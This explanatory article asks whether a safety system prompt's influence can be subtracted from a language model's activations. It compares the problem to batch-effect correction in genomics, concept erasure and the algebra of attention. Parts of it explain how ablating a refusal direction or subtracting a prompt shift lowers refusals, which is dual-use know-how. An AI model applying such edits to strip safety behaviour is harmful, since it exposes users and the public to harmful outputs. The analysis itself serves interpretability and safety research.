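# Can the influence of a safety system prompt be subtracted from a language model's activations?

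## What would it mean to subtract a system prompt?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A system prompt is text that the model's operator places before the user's message to set how the model behaves. According to Anthropic's *system prompts*, a documentation page for its Claude models, the system prompt on the company's website and mobile apps supplies the current date and encourages habits such as formatting code in a standard way. Developers who call the models from their own software do not get this prompt, so the same model runs every day with and without it.

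Many system prompts also carry safety instructions. A safety prompt is a system prompt, or part of one, that tells the model to avoid or refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the text in force from 9 November, which covers topics ranging from product information to tone of voice. Its section on refusals tells the model not to help with weapons or write malicious code even when the user offers a good reason. Operators sometimes use a safety prompt to patch a known weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that the models' answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that changes to the system prompt largely dealt with this while the company worked on a fix in training.

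The effect of a safety prompt varies a good deal. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested three safety prompts on eight small open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions. The standard prompt for Meta's LLaMA-2 cut one model's compliance with harmful questions from 54% to 2%, but a shortened version cut another model's only from 65% to 55%. The standard prompt also raised LLaMA-2's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

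Zheng and colleagues also found that safety prompts tend to shift a query's internal representation toward refusal. If this shift were the same for every query, someone with access to the model's internals could measure it once and subtract it each time to recover the model's behavior without a safety prompt. Whether this works depends on exactly what shifts and what counts as recovering that behavior.

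### Where a prompt sits inside a model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in many open models. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

Each layer adds something to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the rule, which in words is:

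new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The running sum for each token is called the residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Attention carries information to each token from earlier tokens, but never from later ones. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the last step, in which the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

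Attention and MLPs add to the stream, but the amount each adds depends on what the stream already contains. The total is therefore not guaranteed to split into a part from the prompt, which could be subtracted, and a part from the query.

Attention uses two more vectors for every token at every layer, a key and a value. The key helps determine how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is what they receive. The model computes keys and values for the whole prompt, stores them in the key-value cache, and reuses them as it writes instead of recomputing them (*Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, 2026). A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, and *SARP* (2026) uses this fact to speed up serving. A system prompt at the start of the input therefore produces the same cache entries whatever the user asks.

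A system prompt is present in two places while the model answers. It has changed the activations of the tokens that follow it, and its own entries remain in the cache, where every new token of the answer can attend to them. Subtracting a vector from a later token's activation changes that activation but not the prompt's cache entries.

### The prompt shift

Write h(S,q) for the activation at some chosen layer and token when the model receives system prompt S and query q, and h(none,q) for the activation at the same place when it receives q alone. The prompt shift is the difference:

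D(S,q) = h(S,q) − h(none,q)

A definition of the subtraction has to specify a layer and a token. Researchers often use the last token of the input, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position. A shift that is constant at that token in one layer may vary in another layer or a few tokens later.

The additive hypothesis is that, for a given prompt S, D(S,q) is nearly the same vector for all q. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) take activations for the same set of texts or images under two different instructions and compare five kinds of map from one set of activations to the other. The simplest is a translation, x + b, with the same vector b for every input, which corresponds to the additive hypothesis. The others, from least to most general, are rotations with a single rescaling, rotations with a separate rescaling for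 each axis, affine maps (any linear transformation followed by a constant shift), and nonlinear maps. Each kind includes the ones before it, so the researchers can measure how much each added freedom improves the fit.

No one should expect the shifts to be exactly equal, and it helps to split them:

D(S,q) = b(S) + I(S,q)

Here b(S) is the average shift over some set of queries, which estimates the additive effect, and I(S,q) is the interaction, the difference between the shift for query q and that average. Any set of vectors has an average, even if none of them resembles it, so computing an average shift is not evidence for the additive hypothesis. The evidence has to come from how large the interaction is relative to b(S) and whether it points in a direction that affects what the model does. An average taken over cooking questions may also be the wrong vector for questions about explosives.

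Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, defines interaction in a slightly different way, using prompts that combine a persona with a task ("As Warren Buffett, give advice"). Xu records four activations: with both the persona and the task of interest, with the persona alone, with the task alone, and with neither. The interaction is

h(both) − h(persona alone) − h(task alone) + h(neither)

The persona shifts the activation by h(both) − h(task alone) on the task of interest, and by h(persona alone) − h(neither) on a baseline task. The interaction is the difference between these shifts, so it is zero exactly when the persona shifts both activations by the same vector. It is similar to I(S,q), but uses one reference query instead of an average.

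In Xu's experiment "neither" does not mean an empty prompt. The baseline persona is "a thoughtful person". Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, include a baseline with no system prompt, while Cheng and Kriegeskorte compare one instruction with another. These choices give different vectors. If N is a neutral prompt of the same length as S, the shift measured against N is

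h(S,q) − h(N,q) = D(S,q) − D(N,q)

and the neutral prompt's own shift, D(N,q), can be far from zero.

There is some evidence that neutral text placed before a request often changes how readily a model refuses it. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept both images and text. In one condition, a long passage of neutral filler preceded each request, with no image. The filler shifted the refusal threshold of Gemma-3-12B by +0.87, on a scale where positive numbers mean more refusals. The shift was −0.73 for MiMo-VL-7B-RL with its reasoning mode off, and only −0.05 for Qwen3-VL-2B. The filler was not a system prompt, and these numbers describe refusals, not activations. But in a model like Gemma-3-12B, some of the apparent effect of a long safety prompt could come from having more text before the request.

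The right baseline depends on the purpose. Recovering the model as it runs with no system prompt requires the empty baseline. To measure what the safety instructions themselves contribute, researchers need the neutral baseline, which separates the effect of those instructions from the effect of any text of that length.

### Subtraction and ablation

Two different edits go by the name of "removing" something from an activation. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives formulas for both. With a for the activation:

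- Subtraction takes away a fixed vector b, giving a − b.
- Ablation takes away the activation's whole component along a direction r, giving a − ((a·r)/(r·r)) r.

Subtraction shifts every query's activation by the same vector, so the distances between activations don't change. Ablation removes each activation's component along r, whether or not it came from the system prompt, so the amount removed differs between queries.

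For example, suppose that moving a model's activations along one direction, called the refusal direction, makes refusal more or less likely. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the score along this direction is above 1, and that the safety prompt adds 2 to every score.

| Query | No prompt | With prompt | With prompt, subtract 2 | With prompt, ablate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 2, refuses | 4, refuses | 2, refuses | 0, answers |
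| Borderline harmful | 0, answers | 2, refuses | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| Harmless | −3, answers | −1, answers | −3, answers | 0, answers |

The prompt changes the outcome only for the borderline query. Subtracting 2 restores all three original scores, which undoes that change. The model still refuses the plainly harmful query, because that query's original score of 2 came from training, not from the prompt. Ablation sets all three scores to 0, so the model refuses none of the queries.

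Ablation would reduce refusals even if there had never been a prompt, because it removes the model's trained refusals along with the prompt's contribution. A fall in refusals after ablation is therefore poor evidence that the prompt has been cancelled. Perfect subtraction would give an attacker no more than the unprompted model, so the loss of safety would depend on how much of it came from the prompt.

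The example assumed an additive effect. Suppose instead that the prompt adds 1.5 to the plainly harmful query, 3.5 to the borderline one and 1 to the harmless one. The average is still 2. Subtracting 2 leaves the plainly harmful query at 1.5, the harmless one at −4 and the borderline one at 1.5, so the model still refuses a borderline request that it would have answered with no prompt. Because of the interaction between prompt and query, subtracting the correct average fails on the only query where the prompt had changed the model's response.

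### What would count as success

Four standards are in use, and an edit can meet one while failing another:

1. Nobody can tell from the activation whether the prompt was there.
2. The next token matches that of the unprompted model.
3. The whole response matches.
4. The refusal rates match.

To test whether the prompt is still readable, a researcher can train a simple classifier to predict from the activation alone whether the model had the prompt, and check whether it beats chance. An edit can reduce the classifier to chance without restoring the model's unprompted state. In the example above, ablation sets the score to 0 both with and without the prompt, so a classifier using that axis can't distinguish the two cases, but the model still answers a plainly harmful query that the unprompted model refuses. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues more generally that ablation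 removes everything a linear classifier could read about a concept, but may leave an activation that the model can't process properly. One model in that study began to produce nonsense.

Comparing next tokens is closer to comparing behaviour. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers usually compare the two sets of probabilities, often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. Xu computes it over ten tokens while feeding the model a fixed continuation, so that the model's own token choices cannot compound an early error.

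That precaution also hides how the model behaves in real use, when it builds on its own choices and reads the cache again for each new token. A match at the first token can fade as the answer goes on. Whole responses are harder to compare, because a model that samples its words will give different answers to the same question even when nobody has edited anything. Xu lets the model write 80 tokens and looks for words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer. This checks whether some of the content survives, which is a much weaker test than checking whether two sets of responses are alike.

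As a control, Cheng and Kriegeskorte run the model under one instruction and, at a single layer, replace the activation at the last input token with the real one from a run under the other instruction. No fitted vector could be more accurate than that, but the result still differs from running the model under the other instruction because the rest of the context comes from the original run. So if subtraction at one token doesn't fully reproduce the unprompted model, the vector may be accurate, and the edit may just affect too little of the model.

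Refusal rates are what an operator cares about most, and they are also the coarsest of the four measures. Gupta and Tanwisuth borrow a method from the psychology of perception, signal detection theory, to take them apart. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and let z convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

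discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discriminability (d′) is how well the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests. The criterion (c) is how readily it refuses overall, with a lower value meaning more refusals. For example, two models might both refuse 84% of unsafe requests, while the first refuses 16% of safe requests and the second refuses 50%. The first would have a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 0, and the second a d′ of about 1 and a c of about −0.5. A study that counted only refusals of unsafe requests would miss this difference.

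Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly move the criterion, so a study of subtraction needs refusal rates on both safe and unsafe requests to show that subtraction moves the criterion back without changing discriminability. Even then, equal rates can hide differences, because a request that the model newly refuses offsets one that it newly answers. A reply that asks what the user intends or offers a safer alternative also counts as a non-refusal in this scheme, just like one that gives the user everything they asked for.

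## When can a constant offset be removed from data?

Biologists had to subtract unwanted shifts from data long before anyone measured a prompt's effect on a language model. Suppose a laboratory measures the activity of thousands of genes in blood samples from patients and healthy volunteers. It can't process all the samples at once, so it runs half in March and the other half in June with new reagents. The measured activity of nearly every gene is higher in June, although nothing about the volunteers or the disease has changed. This is a batch effect, a difference between groups of measurements caused by how the laboratory took them rather than by what it measured.

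If June added a fixed amount to each gene's reading, the laboratory could estimate that amount, subtract it and analyse all the samples together. This is the additive hypothesis with a batch in place of the prompt and a gene in place of one coordinate of an activation. For about two decades, statisticians have studied when such a subtraction works, and much of what they found also applies to prompts.

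### How ComBat corrects a batch

ComBat is the most common tool for removing batch effects. Johnson and colleagues introduced it in a 2007 paper, whose abstract appears on Boston University's web page *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*. Earlier methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch, and most experiments had far fewer, so they wanted a method that would work reliably with small batches.

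Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, a later paper from Johnson's group, give the model. For gene g in sample j of batch i, the measurement is

Y(i,j,g) = α(g) + X(i,j)β(g) + γ(i,g) + δ(i,g)ε(i,j,g)

- α(g) is the gene's baseline.
- X(i,j)β(g) is the effect of known facts about the sample, called covariates, such as whether it came from a patient.
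- γ(i,g) is the batch offset, the same for every sample in the batch.
- δ(i,g)ε(i,j,g) is random noise, which the batch can stretch or shrink.

The model needs one extra rule. A baseline of 10 with offsets of +1 and +3 predicts the same data as a baseline of 12 with offsets of −1 and +1. ComBat settles the matter by requiring the offsets, weighted by batch size, to sum to zero. *ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites*, which applies the method to brain scans, sets out the correction in three steps:

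1. Standardise. Estimate the baseline, the covariate effects and the typical spread σ of each gene, then compute Z = (Y − α − Xβ)/σ. This leaves the batch effect and the noise, on one scale for all genes.
2. Estimate the batch's offset γ* and spread δ* for each gene from the values of Z. ComBat pulls each estimate toward the average for all genes in that batch, because an extreme value based on five samples is probably partly luck. This is the "empirical Bayes" part of the method.
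3. Adjust. Remove the offset, undo the stretching, and put the baseline and covariate effects back: corrected Y = (σ/δ*)(Z − γ*) + α + Xβ.

Suppose a patient's sample reads 19 for a gene with a baseline of 10, a disease effect of 4 and a spread of 2. The expected value for a patient is 14, so the standardised reading is Z = (19 − 14)/2 = 2.5. If the batch has an offset of 1.5 and a spread of 2 on this scale, the adjusted value is (2/2)(2.5 − 1.5) + 14 = 15. The original reading was 5 units above that of a typical patient, and 4 of those units came from the batch.

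Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues added two options that bring ComBat closer to the prompt problem. One corrects only the mean and leaves the spread alone, which suits data where the spread differs for real reasons, such as when one batch holds cells grown in a dish and another holds patient samples. The other leaves a chosen reference batch unchanged and adjusts the others to match it. If the reference batch is a model's activations without a prompt, and ComBat corrects only the mean without the pull toward the average, it amounts to subtracting one fixed vector from every prompted activation.

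### What the correction needs

ComBat requires the batch of each sample to be known. Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur contrast it with SVA (surrogate variable analysis), which is used when batches are unknown and estimates hidden sources of variation from the measurements. Prompt experiments meet ComBat's requirement because the experimenter knows which runs included the system prompt.

The batches also need to overlap in what they contain. If every March sample came from a patient and every June sample from a healthy volunteer, the difference between the months would be the disease effect plus the batch offset, and no calculation could separate the two. Statisticians call this confounding. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, deliberately created an extreme case. They used SwiFT, a model that summarises a brain scan as a vector called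 an embedding. They began with scans of young people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, then kept only healthy participants from one site and only patients from another. A classifier then distinguished patients from healthy participants with 100% accuracy. When everyone from both sites was included, accuracy was 61%. The classifier could also identify the site perfectly when all the participants were healthy, so the perfect diagnosis almost certainly came from recognising the site.

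When disease and batch partly overlap, subtracting the difference between batch averages also removes part of the disease effect, which is called over-correction. Suppose that a disease raises a gene's reading by 4, that the June batch adds 2, and that patients make up 20% of the March batch and 80% of the June batch. The average rises by 4.4 from March to June, but 2.4 of that comes from June having more patients, so only 2 should be subtracted. ComBat avoids over-correction if the analyst enters disease as a covariate, because it then compares patients with patients and healthy people with healthy people. But the estimated offset still has some error, which shifts all the values in a batch together. An analyst who treats the corrected values as independent measurements will therefore be too confident in the results.

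Walker, Liao and colleagues, in *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data*, separate batch effects from differences between patients by including an identical reference sample in each batch. Any systematic difference in that sample's readings between batches must come from the batches themselves, whatever mix of patients each one contains.

For prompts, the most important requirement is that batch and signal do not interact. ComBat's offset γ(i,g) is the same for every sample in the batch, so it cannot represent June reagents that raise a gene's reading by 3 in one cell type and by 1 in another. Hornung and colleagues say that a model of shifts and stretches is often too simple for real batch effects, though they note that ComBat has greatly reduced such effects in practice.

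Cao and Ma (2025), in *MoDaH achieves rate optimal batch correction*, drop the requirement by giving each cell type its own offset. In their model, measurements of a type k cell in batch b scatter around μ(k) + β(b,k), where μ(k) is the average for that type and β(b,k) is the shift the batch causes in that type. Their algorithm, MoDaH, alternates between guessing each cell's type and estimating the averages and offsets, then subtracts from each cell the offset for its guessed type.

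Cao and Ma also prove a limit on how well any method can do under this model. They compare each correction with that of an oracle that knows every cell's type and every true offset. For n cells, the average squared error in the worst case cannot fall faster than roughly

exp(−SNR²/8) + 1/n

and MoDaH achieves this rate. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how far apart the cell types are within a batch relative to their spread. The first term comes from assigning cells to the wrong type and the second from estimating the offsets. If the types stay hard to tell apart, the error does not shrink to zero however many cells the laboratory measures.

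The proof assumes bell-shaped (Gaussian) scatter within each type, a fixed number of types and batches, and groups of comparable size. It also requires that the offsets be bounded and differ between types, that the separation between types grow without limit, and that the algorithm start from a reasonably good guess. On five real datasets, some of which break these assumptions, MoDaH tied with the established method Harmony at 0.68 on a combined score from 0 to 1, against 0.61 for the uncorrected data. The gain was smaller on a dataset from people with and without type 1 diabetes, where MoDaH scored 0.58 and the uncorrected data 0.57.

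A method called LIGER probably over-corrected one dataset in the same benchmark. The dataset's first batch held only one type of cell, the second held only another, and the third held both in equal numbers. LIGER lowered the score for preserving differences between cell types from 0.78 to 0.47, while the score for removing batch differences stayed about the same as without correction.

### Treating a prompt as a batch

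The correspondence between the two problems is close:

| Laboratory | Language model |
|---|---|
| Batch | With or without the system prompt |
| Sample | Query |
| Gene | One coordinate of the activation |
| Covariate, such as disease | Whether the query is harmful |
| Batch offset | Average prompt shift, b(S) |
| Offset that differs by cell type | Interaction, I(S,q) |

A biology laboratory usually puts each sample in a single batch, but a researcher with access to the model can run the same query with the prompt and without it. In this paired design, every query serves the same purpose as Walker's reference sample. Because both conditions contain the same queries, differences between the queries cannot be confused with the effect of the prompt.

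Pairing also lets the researcher measure the interaction directly instead of assuming there is none. When two blood samples respond differently to a change of batch, some of the difference is measurement noise. A model that processes the same text twice gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so if the prompt shift varies from query to query, the prompt really does affect those queries differently.

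Pairing does not make the interaction small, and errors in the estimated offset may matter more for a safety prompt than for a laboratory batch. If a batch offset and the disease signal point in different directions, a poor estimate of the offset may do little damage, because the error falls mostly outside the direction being studied. Zheng and colleagues found that a safety prompt tends to move activations toward refusal, so an error in the estimated shift is likely to fall along the direction that determines whether the model refuses.

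Suppose a score along this direction averages 2 for harmful queries and −2 for harmless ones, and the prompt raises the harmful average by 3 and the harmless average by 1. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless queries, the average shift is 2.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Overall mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| With prompt | 5 | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| With prompt, subtract 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
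| With prompt, subtract 1 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 6 |

Subtracting 2 restores the overall mean but leaves harmful queries 1 too high and harmless ones 1 too low. Compared with having no prompt, the model is slightly more likely to refuse harmful queries and slightly less likely to refuse harmless ones.

In the last row, the researcher estimates the shift from harmless queries alone, which are easy to collect. Subtracting that estimate fully corrects harmless queries but leaves harmful ones shifted by 2, so two thirds of the prompt's effect remains on the queries it was written for. Estimating the shift from ordinary user traffic is only slightly better. If 90% of the queries are harmless, the average shift is 1.2, and subtracting it leaves harmful queries 1.8 too high.

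Subtracting any constant leaves the gap at 6, so no constant solves this. In signal detection theory, if the spread within each group stays the same, an even shift along this axis changes only the criterion, while this uneven shift also raises discriminability.

Other fixed edits can do better. In this example, subtracting 2 and then multiplying by two thirds returns the scores to exactly 2 and −2. This affine map works because the prompt stretched the scores in proportion to their distance from the middle. Another option, used by MoDaH, is to subtract 3 from the scores of harmful queries and 1 from those of harmless ones, but this requires deciding which queries are harmful. Mistaking a harmful query for a harmless one leaves its score 2 too high, and such mistakes are most likely for borderline queries, where the prompt is also most likely to change the answer.

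### What equal means do and do not guarantee

Subtracting the average shift makes the average activation the same with and without the prompt, which prevents any linear probe from detecting the prompt. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and adds a constant. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept from a model's internal vectors, proves the general result. Let X be the activation and Z the fact to be hidden, here whether the model had the prompt. No linear probe can predict Z from X better than a guess that ignores X if, and only if, the average of X is the same for every value of Z.

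"Better" has a precise meaning here. It refers to the expected loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, and the theorem holds for every loss that is convex, meaning that the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. The logistic loss that researchers commonly use to train probes is convex. One half of the proof takes a single line. For a probe b + WX, convexity gives

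expected loss of b + WX ≥ expected loss of b + W·(average of X given Z)

If the averages are equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction, so using X does not reduce the probe's loss.

Subtracting the average shift between paired prompted and unprompted activations makes the two means equal on the queries used to estimate the shift, so the theorem applies to those queries. *LEACE* also shows that when every point's label is known, the smallest edit that hides the label is to move each class by a constant so that its mean equals the overall mean. For a prompt, this moves the prompted and unprompted activations toward each other until their means meet. Subtracting the full average shift from the prompted activations alone gives the same arrangement of points, with the whole set moved by a constant.

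Language models rely on information that linear probes can read. When *LEACE* removed such information about parts of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69.

The uneven-shift example shows that the guarantee does not rule out every way of detecting the prompt. The unprompted scores are 2 and −2, and the corrected prompted scores are 3 and −3. Both pairs average 0, so a linear probe trained with logistic loss learns nothing. But the linear rule "above 2.5 means prompted" classifies three of the four scores correctly. The theorem allows this because it covers convex losses, not accuracy. A nonlinear rule that uses the distance from 0 classifies all four correctly.

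The later layers of a language model can do the same. Many networks contain units whose output is zero until the input passes a threshold and then rises in proportion to the excess. A unit with a threshold of 2.5 would output 0.5 for the corrected harmful query and 0 for the other three. Its average output would then differ between the prompted and unprompted runs, and a linear probe at the next layer could detect the prompt again. Means that are equal at one layer may not stay equal after a nonlinear step. When *LEACE* edits a whole network, it has to fit the corrections layer by layer, using activations that the earlier corrections have already changed.

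He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information survives in image embeddings of faces after applying LEACE to hide attributes such as smiling. They tested the method on 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe tested on the data used to fit the correction scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

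He and colleagues also show that means can be equal overall but differ within groups, as in the example with harmful and harmless queries. Using hospital X-rays, they tried to hide whether the patient had a chest tube while still allowing a collapsed lung to be detected. After the correction, a reader given the diagnosis could still detect the tube within each diagnosis group, with a score of 0.77. Tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together, which makes the problem worse, but these differences can remain even when the two facts are independent, as a prompt and the harmfulness of a query are in a paired design.

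Their own method equalises the means within each diagnosis group, much like using separate offsets for harmful and harmless queries. It preserved far more of the information needed to detect a collapsed lung, but the chest tube remained about as easy to detect, again at 0.77. So even if we knew the right group for every query, a nonlinear classifier could still detect a prompt whose shifts also varied within each group.

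Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern with ComBat itself, which corrects each feature's spread as well as its mean. They tested whether classifiers could use embeddings from SwiFT and another model, BrainLM, to identify which of nine sites a brain scan came from.

| Embedding and classifier | Site accuracy before ComBat | After ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, linear (two methods) | 94% | 27–29% |
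| BrainLM, nonlinear | 90% | 64% |
| SwiFT, linear (two methods) | 89% | 25–31% |
| SwiFT, nonlinear | 85% | 52% |

One site supplied 28% of the participants, so always guessing that site would score about as well as the linear classifiers did after correction. The nonlinear classifiers still scored roughly twice as high. ComBat corrects each feature separately, so the remaining site information may lie in how features vary together. It may also reflect real differences between the people scanned at each site, although adjusting for age and gender barely changed how the uncorrected embeddings grouped by site.

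Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis as essentially unaffected by the correction. That fits the BrainLM results, but the accuracy of linear classifiers on SwiFT embeddings fell from about 70% to about 60%. ComBat may have removed some of the disorder's signal. It may also have removed a shortcut, since two of the nine sites had scanned only healthy participants and recognising those sites would have helped a classifier with the diagnosis. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart using unpaired data. With a language model, they can subtract the shift, let the remaining layers run, and compare the result with the model's response to the same query without the prompt.

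## Does the way transformers read a prompt produce a constant offset?

In the batch-offset model, a batch adds the same amount to every sample. A system prompt instead affects later tokens through attention, the only part of a transformer that carries information from one token to another. Attention outputs a weighted average. The prompt's tokens add terms to that average, and how far they shift it depends on how much weight they receive and on what the average was without them.

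### One attention head

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head computes a query vector (not to be confused with the user's query) and then does three things:

1. It takes the dot product of the query vector with the key of every token so far, which gives each token a score.
2. It raises e to the power of each score, which gives each token a positive weight w.
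3. It multiplies each token's value v by its weight, adds up the results, and divides by the total weight.

Call the system prompt the prefix and everything after it the content. If P is the total weight on the prefix and C the total weight on the content, then

output = (sum of w·v over prefix + sum of w·v over content) / (P + C)

Without the prefix, the output would be the content sum divided by C. Call this c(x), where x is the vector of the token doing the attending. Let p(x) be the prefix sum divided by P, and let a(x) = P/(P + C) be the share of attention that goes to the prefix. The output is then

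(1 − a(x)) c(x) + a(x) p(x)

He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived this formula for prefix-tuning, a method that trains a set of vectors to go before the input instead of writing a prompt in words. Taking away c(x) gives the shift that the prefix causes:

shift = a(x) [p(x) − c(x)]

Barring coincidences, the shift is the same for every query only if a(x), p(x) and c(x) are all constant. This is unlikely for c(x), because it is what the head reads from the user's message.

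Suppose two queries have the same content output, (1, 0), and the same prefix output, (0, 1), but the prefix receives 10% of query A's attention and 40% of query B's.

| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Without prefix | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| With prefix | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Shift | (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| With prefix, subtract mean shift | (1.15, −0.15) | (0.85, 0.15) |

The mean shift is (−0.25, 0.25), and subtracting it leaves an error of 0.15 in each coordinate. For query A, this is worse than subtracting nothing, because the prefix moved each coordinate by only 0.1.

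The shift can vary even when queries give the prefix the same share of attention. Suppose both queries give it 25%, but their content outputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The shifts are (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Subtracting their mean, (0, 0.25), leaves (0.75, 0) and (−0.75, 0), which are closer together than the original content outputs. Subtracting a fixed vector can't restore the original distance, but an affine map can, because it can also divide by 0.75.

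Anyone who knows the attention weights for a particular query can undo the effect on one head exactly. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, a method for shrinking the key-value cache, give the formula for deleting a single token with attention weight α and value v:

change in output = α/(1 − α) × (output − v)

Removing the influence of a token that gets 10% of the attention requires a correction of one ninth of the distance between the output and the token's value, and this rises to two thirds for a token that gets 40%. The size of the correction therefore depends on the query, because the query affects how much attention the token gets.

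The share a(x) also depends on length. If every token had equal weight, a 300-token prompt would get 94% of the attention after a 20-token question, and 50% once the model had written a 280-token answer. Real heads don't weight tokens equally, but *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a prefix dominates short inputs and has little influence on long ones. So a vector that is the right size for the first word of an answer may be too large for the two-hundredth.

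A layer sums the contributions of its heads, each with its own a(x). Some of the variation in these shares would average out if they varied independently from head to head, but not if many heads gave the prompt more attention for the same queries.

### What a prefix can change within a layer

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) draw two conclusions from the same algebra. First, a prefix cannot change how a head divides its attention among the content tokens. If a token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, and a prefix then takes half of the total, the two words get 30% and 15%, which is still a ratio of two to one.

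Second, a one-token prefix can only move the head's output part of the way toward a fixed vector, the value of that token. The fraction depends on a(x), and for a given fraction, outputs farther from the vector move more. The shift therefore varies with the input. Petrov and colleagues call it a bias in a constant direction, which is easy to mistake for an additive effect.

With a longer prefix, p(x) can vary too, because different queries may attend to different parts of the prompt. In principle it can vary along as many dimensions as the prefix has tokens. But Petrov and colleagues found that attention over the tokens of trained prefixes stayed nearly the same whatever the input was, so p(x) was close to constant. A written safety prompt may behave differently, because a question about explosives could draw more attention to a rule about weapons than a question about soup would.

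Petrov and colleagues also showed that a bias of this kind is enough to switch a model between behaviours. They trained a small transformer on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each, and adding two to each. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each one right about 25% of the time. A trained one-token prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%, and the activations formed a separate cluster for each prefix. They suggest that the attention layer prepares all four answers in parallel and that the bias selects which one the MLP passes on.

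The prefix could not add a new skill. When the model had learned only ascending order, retraining all its weights brought it to 85% on descending order, but a one-token prefix left it at 0%.

Chat models already learn to refuse in training, so a safety prompt may work largely as a selector of this kind. That would explain how a prompt can reliably affect behaviour without having a constant effect on activations. A selector only has to push each activation past some boundary, and it works just as well if some go much further than others. Those differences matter for subtraction, which has to return each activation to where it started.

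### Stacked layers and normalisation

The limits on what a prefix can change apply only to a single layer with fixed inputs. In the first layer, the content tokens enter attention with the same vectors with or without the prompt, apart from any effect of position. By the second layer, attention has already added information from the prompt to those vectors, so the tokens' queries, keys and values have changed.

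Petrov and colleagues work out the consequence for two attention layers with nothing in between. Suppose token i gave a share α(i) of its attention to a one-token prefix in the first layer, and token j gave α(j). In the second layer, the score that i assigns to j is the sum of four terms:

- the original score, multiplied by (1 − α(i))(1 − α(j))
- a term that depends on i's content and the prefix, multiplied by (1 − α(i))α(j)
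- a term that depends on j's content and the prefix, multiplied by α(i)(1 − α(j))
- a term that depends on the prefix alone, multiplied by α(i)α(j).

The new terms can change the ranking of the scores, so the prompt can now affect which of the user's words a token attends to. If c′(x) is the content output after this change, the second layer's shift is

[c′(x) − c(x)] + a(x) [p(x) − c′(x)]

The first bracket is a new source of interaction. It is the difference between how the model processes the user's message with and without the system prompt.

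Wang and colleagues dispute the idea that prefixes can't change attention patterns in large models. They found that adding a trained prefix clearly changed attention over the real input tokens in the final layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They looked at only one example from each of two datasets, but the result fits the two-layer derivation, in which a prefix changes attention in the layers above.

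Another of their measurements is more relevant to the additive hypothesis. They compared activations at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without a trained prefix, using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA subtracts the mean from each set of activations before comparing them, so a prefix that added the same vector to every activation would score exactly 1. The score was 0.88 for a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 for 32 and 0.80 for 64. These prefixes therefore did more than add a constant vector, and the effect of longer prefixes was further from a constant offset. But prefix-tuning inserts trained vectors at every layer, which may distort the activations more than ordinary text of the same length would.

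Normalisation may also make a constant shift affect some activations more than others. Most current models rescale a copy of each token's vector to a standard size before passing it to attention or the MLP. Suppose a prompt adds (0, 3) to every activation, and normalisation divides each vector by its length. The activation (4, 0) becomes (4, 3), so its normalised version changes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). The activation (0, 1) becomes (0, 4), but its normalised version stays (0, 1).

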